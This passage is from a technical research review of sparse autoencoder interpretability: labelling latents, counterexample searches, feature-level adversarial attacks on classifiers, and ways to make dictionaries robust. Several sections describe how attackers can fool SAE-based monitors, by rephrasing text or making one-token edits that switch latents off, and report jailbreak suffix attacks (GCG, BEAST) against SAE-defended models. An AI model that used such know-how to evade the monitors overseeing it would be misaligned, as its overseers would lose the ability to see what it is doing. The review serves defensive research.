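Vague labels also make different latents look alike. He et al. took the 10% of latent pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what share of them had labels among the 10% most similar. The share would be about 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's.

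### Reading a label from the dictionary itself

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also add decoder directions to a model's activations, but they train only on existing labels, without any feedback from measured activations. If v is the decoder direction and n is the average length of the activations at the chosen tokens, each activation h becomes

h′ = h + α · n · v / ‖v‖

The main experiments use α = 0.2. The model's later layers learn to turn this altered activation into a label. Once trained, the model can label a new latent without being given any text that activates it.

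The best version of SAEVerbalizer, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the reference labels for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of latents on three test sets. Before training, the same model agreed for at most 2.5%. But the references are Neuronpedia labels that passed a quality filter, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with them doesn't make a label correct. In some disagreements the new label looks more accurate. Neuronpedia describes one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", the token that activates it most in every top example.

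Skipping the top examples seems to give this method only partial protection from an attacker who tampers with them, as in the earlier attacks on image models, because the training labels still come from such examples. A more basic limitation is that the decoder direction doesn't determine when a latent is active, so a label could describe the direction well and still have poor precision and recall.

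### An agent that looks for counterexamples

The most systematic search for counterexamples to a label concerns latents that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by selecting those whose activity differs most between step-by-step solutions and other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected 100 candidates this way for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, then tested them in two stages.

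In the first stage, they inserted a few of a latent's most activating tokens into ordinary web text, for example three tokens in a passage of 64. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the candidates became more active, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23 to 66% showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

The second stage covered 248 latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro read examples that activated a latent, guessed what pattern the latent responded to, and wrote two kinds of test. Texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning counted as counterexamples if the latent exceeded half its highest activation on the reasoning texts. Paraphrases of reasoning texts that avoided the pattern counted if activation stayed below 5% of that highest value. The search could run for up to ten rounds but usually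 needed only one or two, and none of the 248 latents passed.

Latent 163 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, was strongly active on a passage that planned an explanation of image captioning, with phrases such as "Initially, I need to examine the steps", and on travel advice in which "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path". It was nearly inactive on a paraphrase of the captioning passage that avoided this phrasing. According to Gemini's analysis, the latent responds to a grammatical pattern of purpose, sequence and obligation ("To do this, you first need to..."), whether or not reasoning is involved.

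Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose every reasoning text has a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 1 along one direction. The rest of what makes the text reasoning also has a length of about 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If the directions are all perpendicular, sparse coding subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets anything smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but the varied part keeps only about 1% of its squared length. So the cue gets a clear latent, and the reasoning almost disappears from the sparse code. This is an idealized model, though Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

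The result of zero out of 248 is striking, but the test is strict and "reasoning" is a loose concept. One supposed example of text without reasoning begins with a step-by-step plan for critiquing a novel, which many people would call reasoning. Gemini also both searched for the counterexamples and made the final classification. It would help to run the same search on latents with simple labels, such as a single programming keyword, to see how many survive. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which testing one latent at a time can't rule out.

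### A wrong label or an unreliable latent?

None of this shows that latent 163 is defective. It responds consistently to a recognizable pattern, and its "reasoning" label is wrong. A latent can also have the opposite problem, with a label that holds on nearly all ordinary text but fails when someone adds a carefully chosen, meaningless token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a label as a hypothesis to test on new examples and close negatives, and uses adversarial inputs to find its limits. The kind of counterexample determines which conclusion is justified:

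| Counterexample | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| An ordinary text fits the label but leaves the latent inactive, and a narrower label explains why | The label is too broad |
| Ordinary texts without the labeled concept activate the latent, and they share some other pattern | The label names the wrong pattern |
| A new text closely resembles the activating examples but leaves the latent inactive | The latent misses part of its own concept |
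| An irrelevant token switches the latent, which otherwise follows its label | The latent is open to manipulation |

SAEExplainer's two examples belong in the first row, latent 163 belongs mainly in the second, and the Neuronpedia latent that the word "Mesozoic" switched off belongs in the last.

Telling the first and third rows apart takes a test that doesn't use labels, such as the one in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 texts that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that activated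 it.

By this measure, only about 6% of the latents with good scores had a serious problem of their own. The true share may be higher, because the study dropped about four fifths of its original sample, including latents that were rarely active or that needed a longer context. In preliminary trials, adding the automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general. Such failures come from the label, so a better label would remove them.

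Gradient searches such as GCG could also test labels by finding texts that activate a latent, if human raters then discarded the texts that fit its label. The remaining texts would be counterexamples, but garbled ones would mostly show that the latent can be manipulated. They would be weak evidence of how often the label fails on ordinary text, where most people use it.

A wrong label can be the easier weakness to exploit in a monitor. A user could avoid activating a "reasoning" latent like number 163 by rephrasing the text, without a GPU or access to the model's weights. If the latent were relabeled, the monitor's operator would at least know what it responds to. Relabeling wouldn't help with a latent that a meaningless token can switch off, because no readable label could list all the tokens that have this effect.

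## Can dictionary directions be used to construct adversarial inputs?

Attackers can use dictionary directions to construct adversarial inputs, at least for image classifiers, although the direct evidence comes mainly from one 2026 study. An attacker picks a latent that pushes the classifier toward a wrong class, adds the property the latent's label describes to an image, and checks whether the prediction changes. This tests both what activates the latent and how the latent affects the model's output, whereas searching for counterexamples to a label tests only what activates the latent.

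Researchers call such attacks feature-level because they add something that a person can see and describe, such as a baseball, instead of faint noise. (Typographic attacks on CLIP are one example.)

### Pasting one picture into another

For image models, the method is older than SAEs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what the image classifier InceptionV1 represents. They collected about a million activations, placed similar ones next to each other, and showed each small region of the map as a synthetic picture. They also estimated how much each region contributes to each class.

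In a comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one region seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. A baseball was therefore pasted into a photograph of a grey whale, which changed the top prediction to "great white shark" when the ball was small and to "baseball" when it was larger. Adding noodles to a frying pan was meant to change the prediction to "wok", but this patch had less effect.

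Carter and colleagues then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images of the original class. The patches changed the classification of about two in five images to the intended class, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because any patch hides part of the original object. They note that they tested only one model and that patches made by direct optimization work far more reliably.

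In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical formulas instead of inspecting pictures. For a network trained to recognize scenes, they marked the pixels on which each unit of the last convolutional layer was most active. They then looked for a combination of labeled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered the same pixels. The weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class.

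One unit that contributes to "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Recoloring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and the same edit worked on several other networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". That edit didn't work on the other networks, so the effect was probably a quirk of the first one.

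The formulas fit the units loosely. Even when formulas could contain up to ten concepts, the pixels a formula covered and the pixels where the unit was active had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.10. Mu and Andreas report a few successful attacks but no overall success rate, and they warn against treating the formulas as proof of cause and effect.

### Generating the property instead

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, worked in the opposite direction. They first optimized an attack, then looked at it to see which property might be responsible. Their method uses BigGAN, a network that generates images. They alter BigGAN's internal activations by δ, paste the resulting patch into photographs, and adjust δ to minimize

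average over x, t and l of [ loss(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target class) + R ]

Here A is the photograph x with the patch at position l after a random distortion t, such as a rotation or blur, and C is the classifier. The attacker doesn't control x, t or l, so the patch has to work across many photographs, positions and distortions. The term R penalizes fine-grained noise. In some versions it also rewards patches that look realistic and clearly resemble a class other than the target.

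The patches covered a sixteenth of the image. Casper and colleagues printed ten of the best from a set of 100 and photographed each next to nine household objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, more than half of what the patches achieved on digital images. But the standard deviation was 0.32, so results varied a lot between photographs.

An optimized patch may look like colored balls but work because of some texture that nobody notices. Casper and colleagues tested for this by replacing the patches with natural photographs. Patches that changed the classifier's label from "bee" to "fly" contained colored circles, so they pasted a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. Pasting in blue objects also made it label Indian elephants as African ones.

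The result depends heavily on the original class. When Casper and colleagues pasted small pictures of the target class into random photographs, average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. Adding a traffic light to a photograph of a bee can apparently do more than adding a picture of a fly would, because bees already resemble flies to the classifier. Casper and colleagues also generated images that maximize each class on its own, and found little sign of traffic lights in those for "fly" and no extra blue in those for "African elephant".

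These pasted attacks are a proof of concept. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most class pairs. They show the six most successful results out of 50 images, so we can't compare their success rate with Carter and colleagues' rate of two in five.

### What a dictionary adds

All three methods need a person to spot a suspicious property, or an optimizer to produce one. A dictionary supplies thousands of candidates at once, each with a label and a direction. If the classifier's last step is linear, their effects on the output are also easy to calculate. Let w_a and w_b be the weight vectors for the original and the wrong class, and d_j the decoder direction of latent j. Raising the latent by δ then changes the wrong class's lead by

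δ · (w_b − w_a) · d_j

An attacker can compute the product (w_b − w_a) · d_j for every latent and start with the largest. If the original class leads class b by 2 and the product is 0.5, the latent has to rise by more than 4 for class b to overtake it. At earlier layers the calculation is only approximate, because the network's later steps aren't linear.

Ranking latents by how active they are would give a different list. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the CLIP latents that matter most for reconstructing an activation need not be the ones that help classify the image. Amplifying all of an image's active latents raised accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points, while a selective version raised it by up to 21.4. The selective version also used similar images and their true labels, so the gap isn't due only to the choice of latents. When it used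 CLIP's predicted labels instead, the gain in the same setting was still 15.2 points.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, measures how much a classifier relies on a latent by editing the classifier's weights. He trained small SAEs on the last layer of two image classifiers, mostly with ten classes of photographs. To suppress a latent, he multiplies the weight between entry j of the activation and each class by

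max(0, 1 − α · |c_j|)

where c_j is entry j of the latent's decoder direction and α sets the strength of the edit. The critical threshold α_crit is the value at which the activation's total contribution to the correct class falls to zero. For weak edits it is approximately z / R, where z is the original contribution and R is the same sum with each term multiplied by |c_j|.

Suppose three entries contribute 4, 1 and −2 to the score for "church", and their |c_j| values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Then z is 3 and R is 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1, so α_crit is about 1.4. A lower α_crit means the class tolerates less editing.

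In one test, the classifier labeled a photograph of both a church and a golf ball as "church". Either suppressing the church latent or strengthening the golf ball latent changed the label to "golf ball". On the test set, suppressing the church latent reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected other classes. Suppressing a latent for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but hardly affected accuracy on churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier can still recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass.

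However, the factor depends only on the decoder direction, so the edit shrinks the same entries of every image's activation whether or not the latent is active. Other latents that use those entries shrink too. The threshold therefore measures how much a class relies on a group of entries that the latent uses heavily, rather than on the latent alone. Flovik does not test whether classes with low thresholds are easier to attack, leaving that to future work, and the procedure never produces an altered image.

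*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes suppressing latents to test hypotheses about vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes edits to latents in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. These edits change the generated images but don't attack a classifier.

### From an edited latent to an image

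Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, come closest to a feature-level attack built from a dictionary, although their purpose is to find and repair a classifier's bad habits. For photographs they use CLIP and a public dictionary with 6,144 latents:

1. Encode a photograph with CLIP and compute its latents.
2. Move one latent to the highest or lowest value it reaches on a validation set, whichever favors the other class.
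3. Use a linear approximation of the classifier to predict whether this is enough to change the decision, and drop the edit if it isn't.
4. Turn the edited activation into an image with a generator that also receives a code for the original photograph's layout and texture.
5. Give the new image to the real classifier.
6. Encode the image again and check that the latent moved in the intended direction.

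An edit counts as a verified flip only if it passes the last two steps. In one experiment, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to separate fireboats from lifeboats on photographs they had selected so that water jets would reveal the class. The linear approximation predicted 444 flips for the water jet latent. The real classifier changed its decision on 109 of the generated images, and 92 passed both checks. A latent labeled "hertfordshire" ranked second in importance by predicted flips, but only 4 of its 309 predicted flips passed.

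A flip can fail even when the latent is relevant, because the linear approximation was wrong or the generator failed to draw the property. The water jet result is partly circular, because Bender and colleagues had used the same latent to select the training photographs. They describe the result as a check on their ranking, not a discovery.

In another experiment, on freight and passenger cars, nothing was planted. The generated images showed that a latent labeled "tracks" stands for a view down a receding railway line, and the edit often removed the car. The classifier then labeled the empty track a freight car. So the classifier responds to this kind of scene, but the label "tracks" was too broad, and a person could see this only by comparing the images. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) also uses reconstructed images to work out what a latent means.

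This shortcut may matter little in practice, since the classifier made only two errors on 45 real photographs with tracks. Bender and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the edits for this classifier redraw the whole scene, which makes it hard to attribute the flip to one property.

A generated image could also fool the classifier with hidden noise. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an earlier version of the work without SAEs, guards against this by counting a flip only if a second classifier also changes its decision. The second classifier is trained from scratch to imitate the first, so noise that exploits the first one's particular weights should fail. But some patterns fool both, so someone still has to look at the images. On photographs of faces, a rival method scored 96.5%, compared with 58.9% for the paper's own method, and Bender and Morik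 attribute part of the rival's score to masks and textures that it painted over the faces.

### What a successful attack shows

A label and an effect are separate claims. The label says that a property in the image activates the latent, and the claimed effect is that the latent changes the output. Editing an activation tests only the second claim, because the researcher sets the latent by hand. Adding the property to an image can test both, provided that the researcher also measures the latent:

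| Latent responds to the added property | Output shifts as predicted | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The result supports both the label and a causal role for the latent. |
| Yes | No | The result supports the label but not the effect. |
| No | Yes | The model responds to the property by some other route. |
| No | No | The result supports neither, even if editing the activation works. |

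The last row covers a latent that changes the prediction only when someone edits the activation. Its direction influences the model, but its name could be wrong. The edit may also have produced an activation that no real image would produce.

"As predicted" should mean the size of the shift as well as its direction. If the SAE reads the same layer as a linear classifier, the change in the wrong class's lead is exactly

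Σ_j Δz_j · (w_b − w_a) · d_j + (w_b − w_a) · Δe

where Δz_j is the change in latent j and Δe is the change in the reconstruction error. Suppose that pasting in a water jet raises the jet latent by 5, its product with the class weights is 0.4, and the lead changes by 6. The latent accounts for 2 of the 6, and the other 4 came through other latents or the error. Bender and colleagues check only that the latent moved in the right direction, so a verified flip could owe most of its effect to something else.

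The fireboat and freight car experiments also can't establish that a latent plays a causal role inside the classifier, because the dictionary describes CLIP's activations while the classifier uses DINOv3's. The results can show that the classifier responds to water jets, but testing a latent's role requires a dictionary trained on the attacked model. A researcher could then hold the latent at its original value while the model processes the edited image. If the prediction no longer changes, the effect depended on that latent.

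A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the pasted object may be too small or the latent may need more context than its label suggests. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a CLIP latent for a "roaring face" that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Pasting in only the image region where such a latent is most active might have no effect, even though the label is right.

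Successful attacks don't always expose a fault in the interpretation either. If a latent for colored circles responds to the traffic light beside the bee, the interpretation is correct, and the error comes from the classifier's association between colored circles and flies. The baseball example does expose a fault, because someone who had labeled that activation pattern "shark's mouth" would have misread the picture of the whale, just as the classifier did.

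## Can dictionaries be trained to resist manipulation?

It may be possible to train a dictionary whose latents resist manipulation, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it. Researchers have made latents more consistent on ordinary text or across training runs, but none appears to have attacked the resulting dictionary with a search like the one Li and colleagues used. The evidence that each method would help against manipulation is therefore indirect.

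### Hiding words during training

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text but not the loss. They replace each token with "..." at a probability of 0.3, run the language model on the result, and train the SAE on the activations as usual.

Random masking is mainly meant to reduce feature absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent when two concepts often occur together, and masking breaks up such combinations.

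With 20 active latents per token, the results before and after masking were as follows (higher is better):

| Test | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to absorption | 86.1 → 88.5 | 90.8 → 94.6 |
| Identifying concepts from a few latents | 73.5 → 75.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
| Share of variance explained | 72.2 → 71.3 | 53.5 → 53.1 |

Probes on the latents also did better on eight datasets that differed from the probes' training data, by 1.5% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but they still did worse than probes on the model's own activations. The gains are small, the tables give no error margins, and some results reverse when more latents are active. With 80 active latents, for example, Gemma's absorption score fell from 99.0 to 97.3.

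None of these tests involves an attacker, and the training doesn't directly reward stable latents either. If h′ is the activation from the masked text, the loss is

‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ · (total strength of the latents on h′)

The training loss doesn't include the activation from the original text, so an SAE could use completely different latents for the masked and unmasked versions of a sentence and still have a low loss. The masking is also random, while an attacker tries thousands of tokens and keeps the most damaging one. Training on masked text might still help somewhat, and running the one-token attacks on these SAEs would be an easy way to find out.

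### The loss that adversarial training would need

Adversarial training would penalize the change in latents directly. If C(x) is the set of edits that the attacker may make to a text x, the loss would be

ordinary SAE loss + λ · max ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖² over x′ in C(x)

Each training step searches for the edit that changes the latents most, then adjusts the SAE to make that change smaller.

An SAE can reduce this penalty without becoming more robust. If it halves its encoder weights, biases and thresholds and doubles its decoder directions, every latent becomes half as strong and the penalty falls to a quarter, but the same edits still switch the same latents on or off. Fixing the length of the decoder directions, which is already common practice, prevents this rescaling. The SAE could also reduce the penalty by making its latents respond less to all inputs.

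A method called FARE, which *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) uses to make encoders more robust, guards against that second problem. It freezes a copy of the original encoder, E_orig, and trains the new encoder E to minimize the average of

max ‖E(x′) − E_orig(x)‖² over x′ in C(x)

In an SAE version, the new SAE's latents on the edited text would have to match the original SAE's latents on the unedited text. The new latents couldn't all become inactive, because the target stays fixed. But the new SAE would also learn to reproduce any mistakes the original makes on unedited text.

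No one seems to have published an SAE trained with either loss. The most similar methods have different goals. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) trains an older kind of sparse model against worst-case perturbations, but it penalizes poor reconstructions rather than changes in the code. In a large dictionary, such a penalty can miss changes in the code because quite different sets of latents can give similar reconstructions. *C²R* (2026) adds a consistency penalty to SAE training, but the penalty applies to latents with similar directions and is meant to stop them from splitting or absorbing one another's concepts.

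Computation is probably not the main obstacle. Searching through the language model at every training step would be slow, but the model's activations don't depend on the SAE, so researchers could compute many of them once and reuse them. For 10,000 texts with 1,000 one-token edits each, they would store 10 million activations, which take about 72 gigabytes at 3,584 16-bit entries each. Training could then penalize whichever stored edit currently changes the latents most. Choosing among stored edits is weaker than a fresh search, so the final test would have to include a fresh search.

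### Training on paraphrases

Huang and colleagues come closest to training for stability. After tracing the loss of rare latents to the TopK cutoff, they added a penalty for latents that are active on a text but rank too low on its paraphrase x′:

λ · average of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′))) over the latents i active on the original

Here a_i(x′) is the pre-activation of latent i on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a soft average over the eight latents just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero once a_i(x′) exceeds B(x′) by γ = 0.01.

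They compared this "rank stabilization" with other objectives on GPT-2:

| Training objective | Rare latents that survive a paraphrase | Reconstruction error | Latents that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5% | 0.88 | 97% |
| Same active latents on both texts | 65.5% | 0.89 | 97% |
| Wider gap at the cutoff for all inputs | 42.8% | 3.58 | 73% |
| Rank stabilization | 70.7% | 0.89 | 97% |

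Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff halved the share of inputs with a very small gap, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error, and fewer rare latents survived. Rank stabilization left the gaps about as small as before and changed which latents ended up above the cutoff.

The 70.7% comes from the texts that Huang and colleagues used to choose their settings. On 856 new texts, survival rose by 8.8 points, from 46.7% to 55.5%. It rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma result is discouraging because Li and colleagues attacked SAEs for the same model.

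There are also reasons to doubt that the method would stop a deliberate attack. Paraphrases aren't worst-case edits. Huang and colleagues also average the activations over a text's tokens before comparing the two versions, which may hide large changes at single tokens. Their penalty mostly helps latents near the cutoff, but the one-token attacks could switch off latents that had been very active.

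Another idea is to shrink the encoder's weights. If an edit changes the model's activation vector by Δh, it can't move the pre-activation of a latent with encoder weights w by more than ‖w‖ · ‖Δh‖. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on squared weights to SAEs for a model with 70 million parameters. The "stable" in the title refers to consistency between training runs. Among latents that still worked, the share that recurred in runs with different random seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one SAE, and the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. Smaller weights also don't guarantee robustness, because the margins an attack must overcome may shrink along with them.

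### Encoders that search for the code

If the amortization gap causes part of the fragility, a better encoder might help. O'Neill and colleagues got more accurate codes on artificial data by adding a hidden layer, at little extra cost. Another option is matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
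2. Find the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Add that latent to the code and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the encoder doesn't count the same part of the activation twice. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses this property to recover features arranged in a hierarchy, such as a general concept and its special cases.

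Matching pursuit can still make the mistakes an attacker wants. In the earlier example of a hundred weak features that add up to a false reading, the absent target has a dot product of 0.5 and each real feature has about 0.1, so matching pursuit would choose the absent target first, at a strength of 0.5.

Matching pursuit can also be less stable than a one-pass encoder. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.9, and an activation's dot products with them are 1.00 and 0.99. Matching pursuit picks the first latent at strength 1.00, which leaves 0.09 for the second. If an attacker raises the second dot product to 1.01, which takes a shift shorter than 0.05, matching pursuit picks the second latent instead, and the first drops from 1.00 to 0.09. A one-pass encoder's readings would hardly change.

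For Gemma 2 9B and a dictionary of 131,000 latents, a hundred steps take about 47 billion multiplications per token, roughly five times as many as the model itself needs. That much computation is acceptable for an audit of a few thousand tokens but heavy for a monitor that reads everything. Storing the overlap between every pair of directions would avoid most of the repeated work, but it would require keeping about 17 billion numbers in memory.

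### Directions that overlap less

Interference comes from overlapping directions, so one could also penalize the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add to the reconstruction loss

λ · Σ (d_i · d_j)² over pairs of decoder directions

The 65,536 latents form about two billion pairs, so the penalty is computed at each step on a random sample of 1,024 latents. The decoder is then frozen, the SAE is inserted halfway through Gemma 2 2B, and the language model is fine-tuned on math problems with the SAE in place.

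Miller and colleagues tested whether a change to one latent affects the others. In each of 30 word problems, they swapped the latent for one first name with the latent for another, trying every combination of 12 names. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without the penalty, while accuracy on the problems was about the same. The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on a measure of how much the swap changed the use of latents overall, but the two weaker penalties did worse. They leave open whether their method also reduces adversarial vulnerability.

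Geometry limits how far this remedy can go. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square over all pairs) can't be smaller than

√( (d/m − 1) / (d − 1) )

For this dictionary, with m = 2,304, the limit is 0.0205. Random directions already have a typical overlap of about 0.0208, so a penalty can remove the extra overlap that training creates but almost nothing more. Lowering the overlap in the hundred-feature example from 0.1 to 0.02 would reduce the false reading from 0.5 to 0.1, but an attacker who could raise 500 features the same way would bring it back to 0.5.

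Less overlap does make it easier to tell which features are present. By a theorem that Miller and colleagues restate, only one code with at most K active latents can produce a given activation if

K < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. With μ = 0.1, this guarantees a unique code only for up to five active latents. Even at the geometric limit of 0.0205 it covers no more than 24, and many SAEs have far more active latents than that. Sulam and colleagues' stability guarantee also becomes stronger as the overlaps shrink.

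The method loses some accuracy about the original model, because that model may represent "Monday" and "Tuesday" in similar directions while the dictionary forces them apart. Miller and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning the model to suit the dictionary. Their latents then describe the fine-tuned model, which doesn't help an auditor who wants to know about the version a company has already deployed.

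### Changing the model or discarding latents

Changing the SAE can't reduce how far a single token moves the model's activation. That requires making the model itself more robust. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct robust image models better, but they didn't test whether the latents were harder to manipulate.

Some kinds of robust training could even make SAE latents more misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes latent adversarial training, where "latent" refers to the model's activations, not to units of an SAE. The method searches for a shift δ, of length less than 6, that pushes the model toward a harmful answer when added to the activations at several layers. It then trains the model to give a harmless answer despite the shift. If the later layers learn to ignore such shifts, an SAE applied to the shifted activations will still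 show them, so its latents would change while the output stayed the same.

Li and colleagues suggest a less demanding remedy, which is to use their attacks to find and filter out unreliable latents. Their results make this look difficult, because about 90% of the latents they selected could be switched off. Filtering might leave a monitor that relied on 50 such latents with five. The success rates are also averages over attacks at different positions in the text, so a filter that rejected a latent after any successful attack would leave even fewer.

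The latents that pass may not be useful, since many of them are probably dead or almost always active. A latent that survives one search may also fail a longer one. Weighting each latent by how much effort it takes to switch might work better.

### Putting an SAE inside the model

An SAE can also be used to defend the model, which is easy to confuse with making the SAE itself robust. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so the later layers never receive the original. They then try to make the model answer harmful requests by adding a suffix of up to 20 tokens.

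The attacks optimized suffixes separately for each version of the model, including the SAE where there was one. Across six models, the median success rate of GCG fell from 55% to 19%. For BEAST, a search that doesn't use gradients, it fell from 19% to 10%.

In the results for individual models, harmful requests succeeded at a median rate of about 26% without any suffix. They succeeded less often with BEAST's suffixes, so BEAST was a weak attack here. Inserting the SAE cut the no-suffix rate to about 13%, so part of the SAE's benefit may come from a general change in the model's behavior rather than from resistance to attacks.

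Knowing about the defense can help the attacker. For Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimized on the undefended model succeeded against the SAE-defended model 9% of the time, while those optimized on the defended model succeeded 38% of the time. More computation might help too. When Saiyed and colleagues optimized suffixes on the defended Llama 8B, the suffixes worked on the undefended version 24% of the time after 500 search steps and 64% of the time after 1,500.

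Sparser SAEs blocked more of the attack suffixes developed on the ordinary model. On Gemma 2 9B, these suffixes succeeded 77% of the time without an SAE, 21% with an SAE that had 310 active latents, and 0.9% with one that had 11. The success rate also depended on the SAE's position, at 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5 and 51% with one at layer 35.

These numbers all measure whether the model gives a harmful answer. If a suffix replaced every active latent and the model still refused, that would count as a success for the defense, even though anyone reading the latents would be misled. Saiyed and colleagues also compared the latents that different suffixes activate. Attack suffixes had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.36 with one another and 0.09 with random text. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks share a common set of latents, but random texts overlapped with one another almost as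 much, at 0.33.

Inserting the SAE helps a monitor because the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so an attacker can no longer hide a change in the reconstruction error. But small changes in the latents' strengths could still matter, and the model has to run on imperfect copies of its own activations.

### Stable latents can miss real changes

Any method that makes latents less sensitive to small changes may also make them miss small changes that matter. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 0.4 when its concept is absent and 1.2 when it is present, and an attacker can move it by 0.7 in either direction. A threshold above 1.1 prevents spurious activation, and one below 0.5 prevents suppression. No threshold does both, and raising it to prevent spurious activation makes suppression easier. A single threshold can prevent both only if the two values are more than 1.4 apart, or if the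 attacker can move the pre-activation less.

The same problem affects adversarial training, because someone has to choose the set of edits C(x) that should leave the latents unchanged. For images this is fairly easy, since a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters what a picture shows. But a one-token edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example by inserting "not". An SAE trained to be insensitive to all one-token edits would become insensitive to negation, which at least some SAEs already represent poorly. An attacker could then change the meaning of a request, and perhaps the model's behavior, without changing the latents.

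The size of the shift in the activation is not a reliable sign of whether an edit changed the text's meaning, because a misspelled word can move the activation a long way and a meaningful edit may move it very little. The SAE has to learn which changes to ignore. In the example from *Beyond a Bag of Features*, the latents for "shovel" should stay active when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel", but a latent for the color should switch on.

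Huang and colleagues' results hint at the trade-off. With rank stabilization, the share of active latents that stayed active on a paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%. But the gap between paraphrases and mismatched texts, which have a different meaning, grew by only one point, from 23.8 to 24.8. The share that stayed active on mismatched texts must therefore have risen by about 5.5 points, so most of the improvement came from latents staying active more often regardless of meaning.

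A more promising loss might penalize both latents that change between paraphrases and latents that stay the same between sentences with different meanings, such as "There is a small pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion". People or a language model would have to label the pairs, and the result would need testing against both kinds of attack. It might not work even on ordinary text. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a contrastive objective, which is a common way to train on pairs, lowered the survival of rare latents from 58.5% to 50.5%.

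## Can latents that are open to manipulation still count as evidence about a model?

Latents can still be useful evidence even if someone could manipulate them, but how useful they are depends on what a person concludes from them and on who chose the input. Three conclusions are common, and each can fail in its own way:

| Conclusion | How it can fail on ordinary inputs | What an attacker can add |
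|---|---|---|
| The latent is active, so its concept is present | The label is wrong or too broad | Spurious activation |
| The latent is active, so the model is using the concept | Later layers ignore the latent's direction, or respond to it in an unexpected way | An input that activates the latent without affecting the output |
| The latent is silent, so its concept is absent | The latent covers only part of the concept, or the dictionary has no latent for it | Suppression |

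### The odds with and without an attacker

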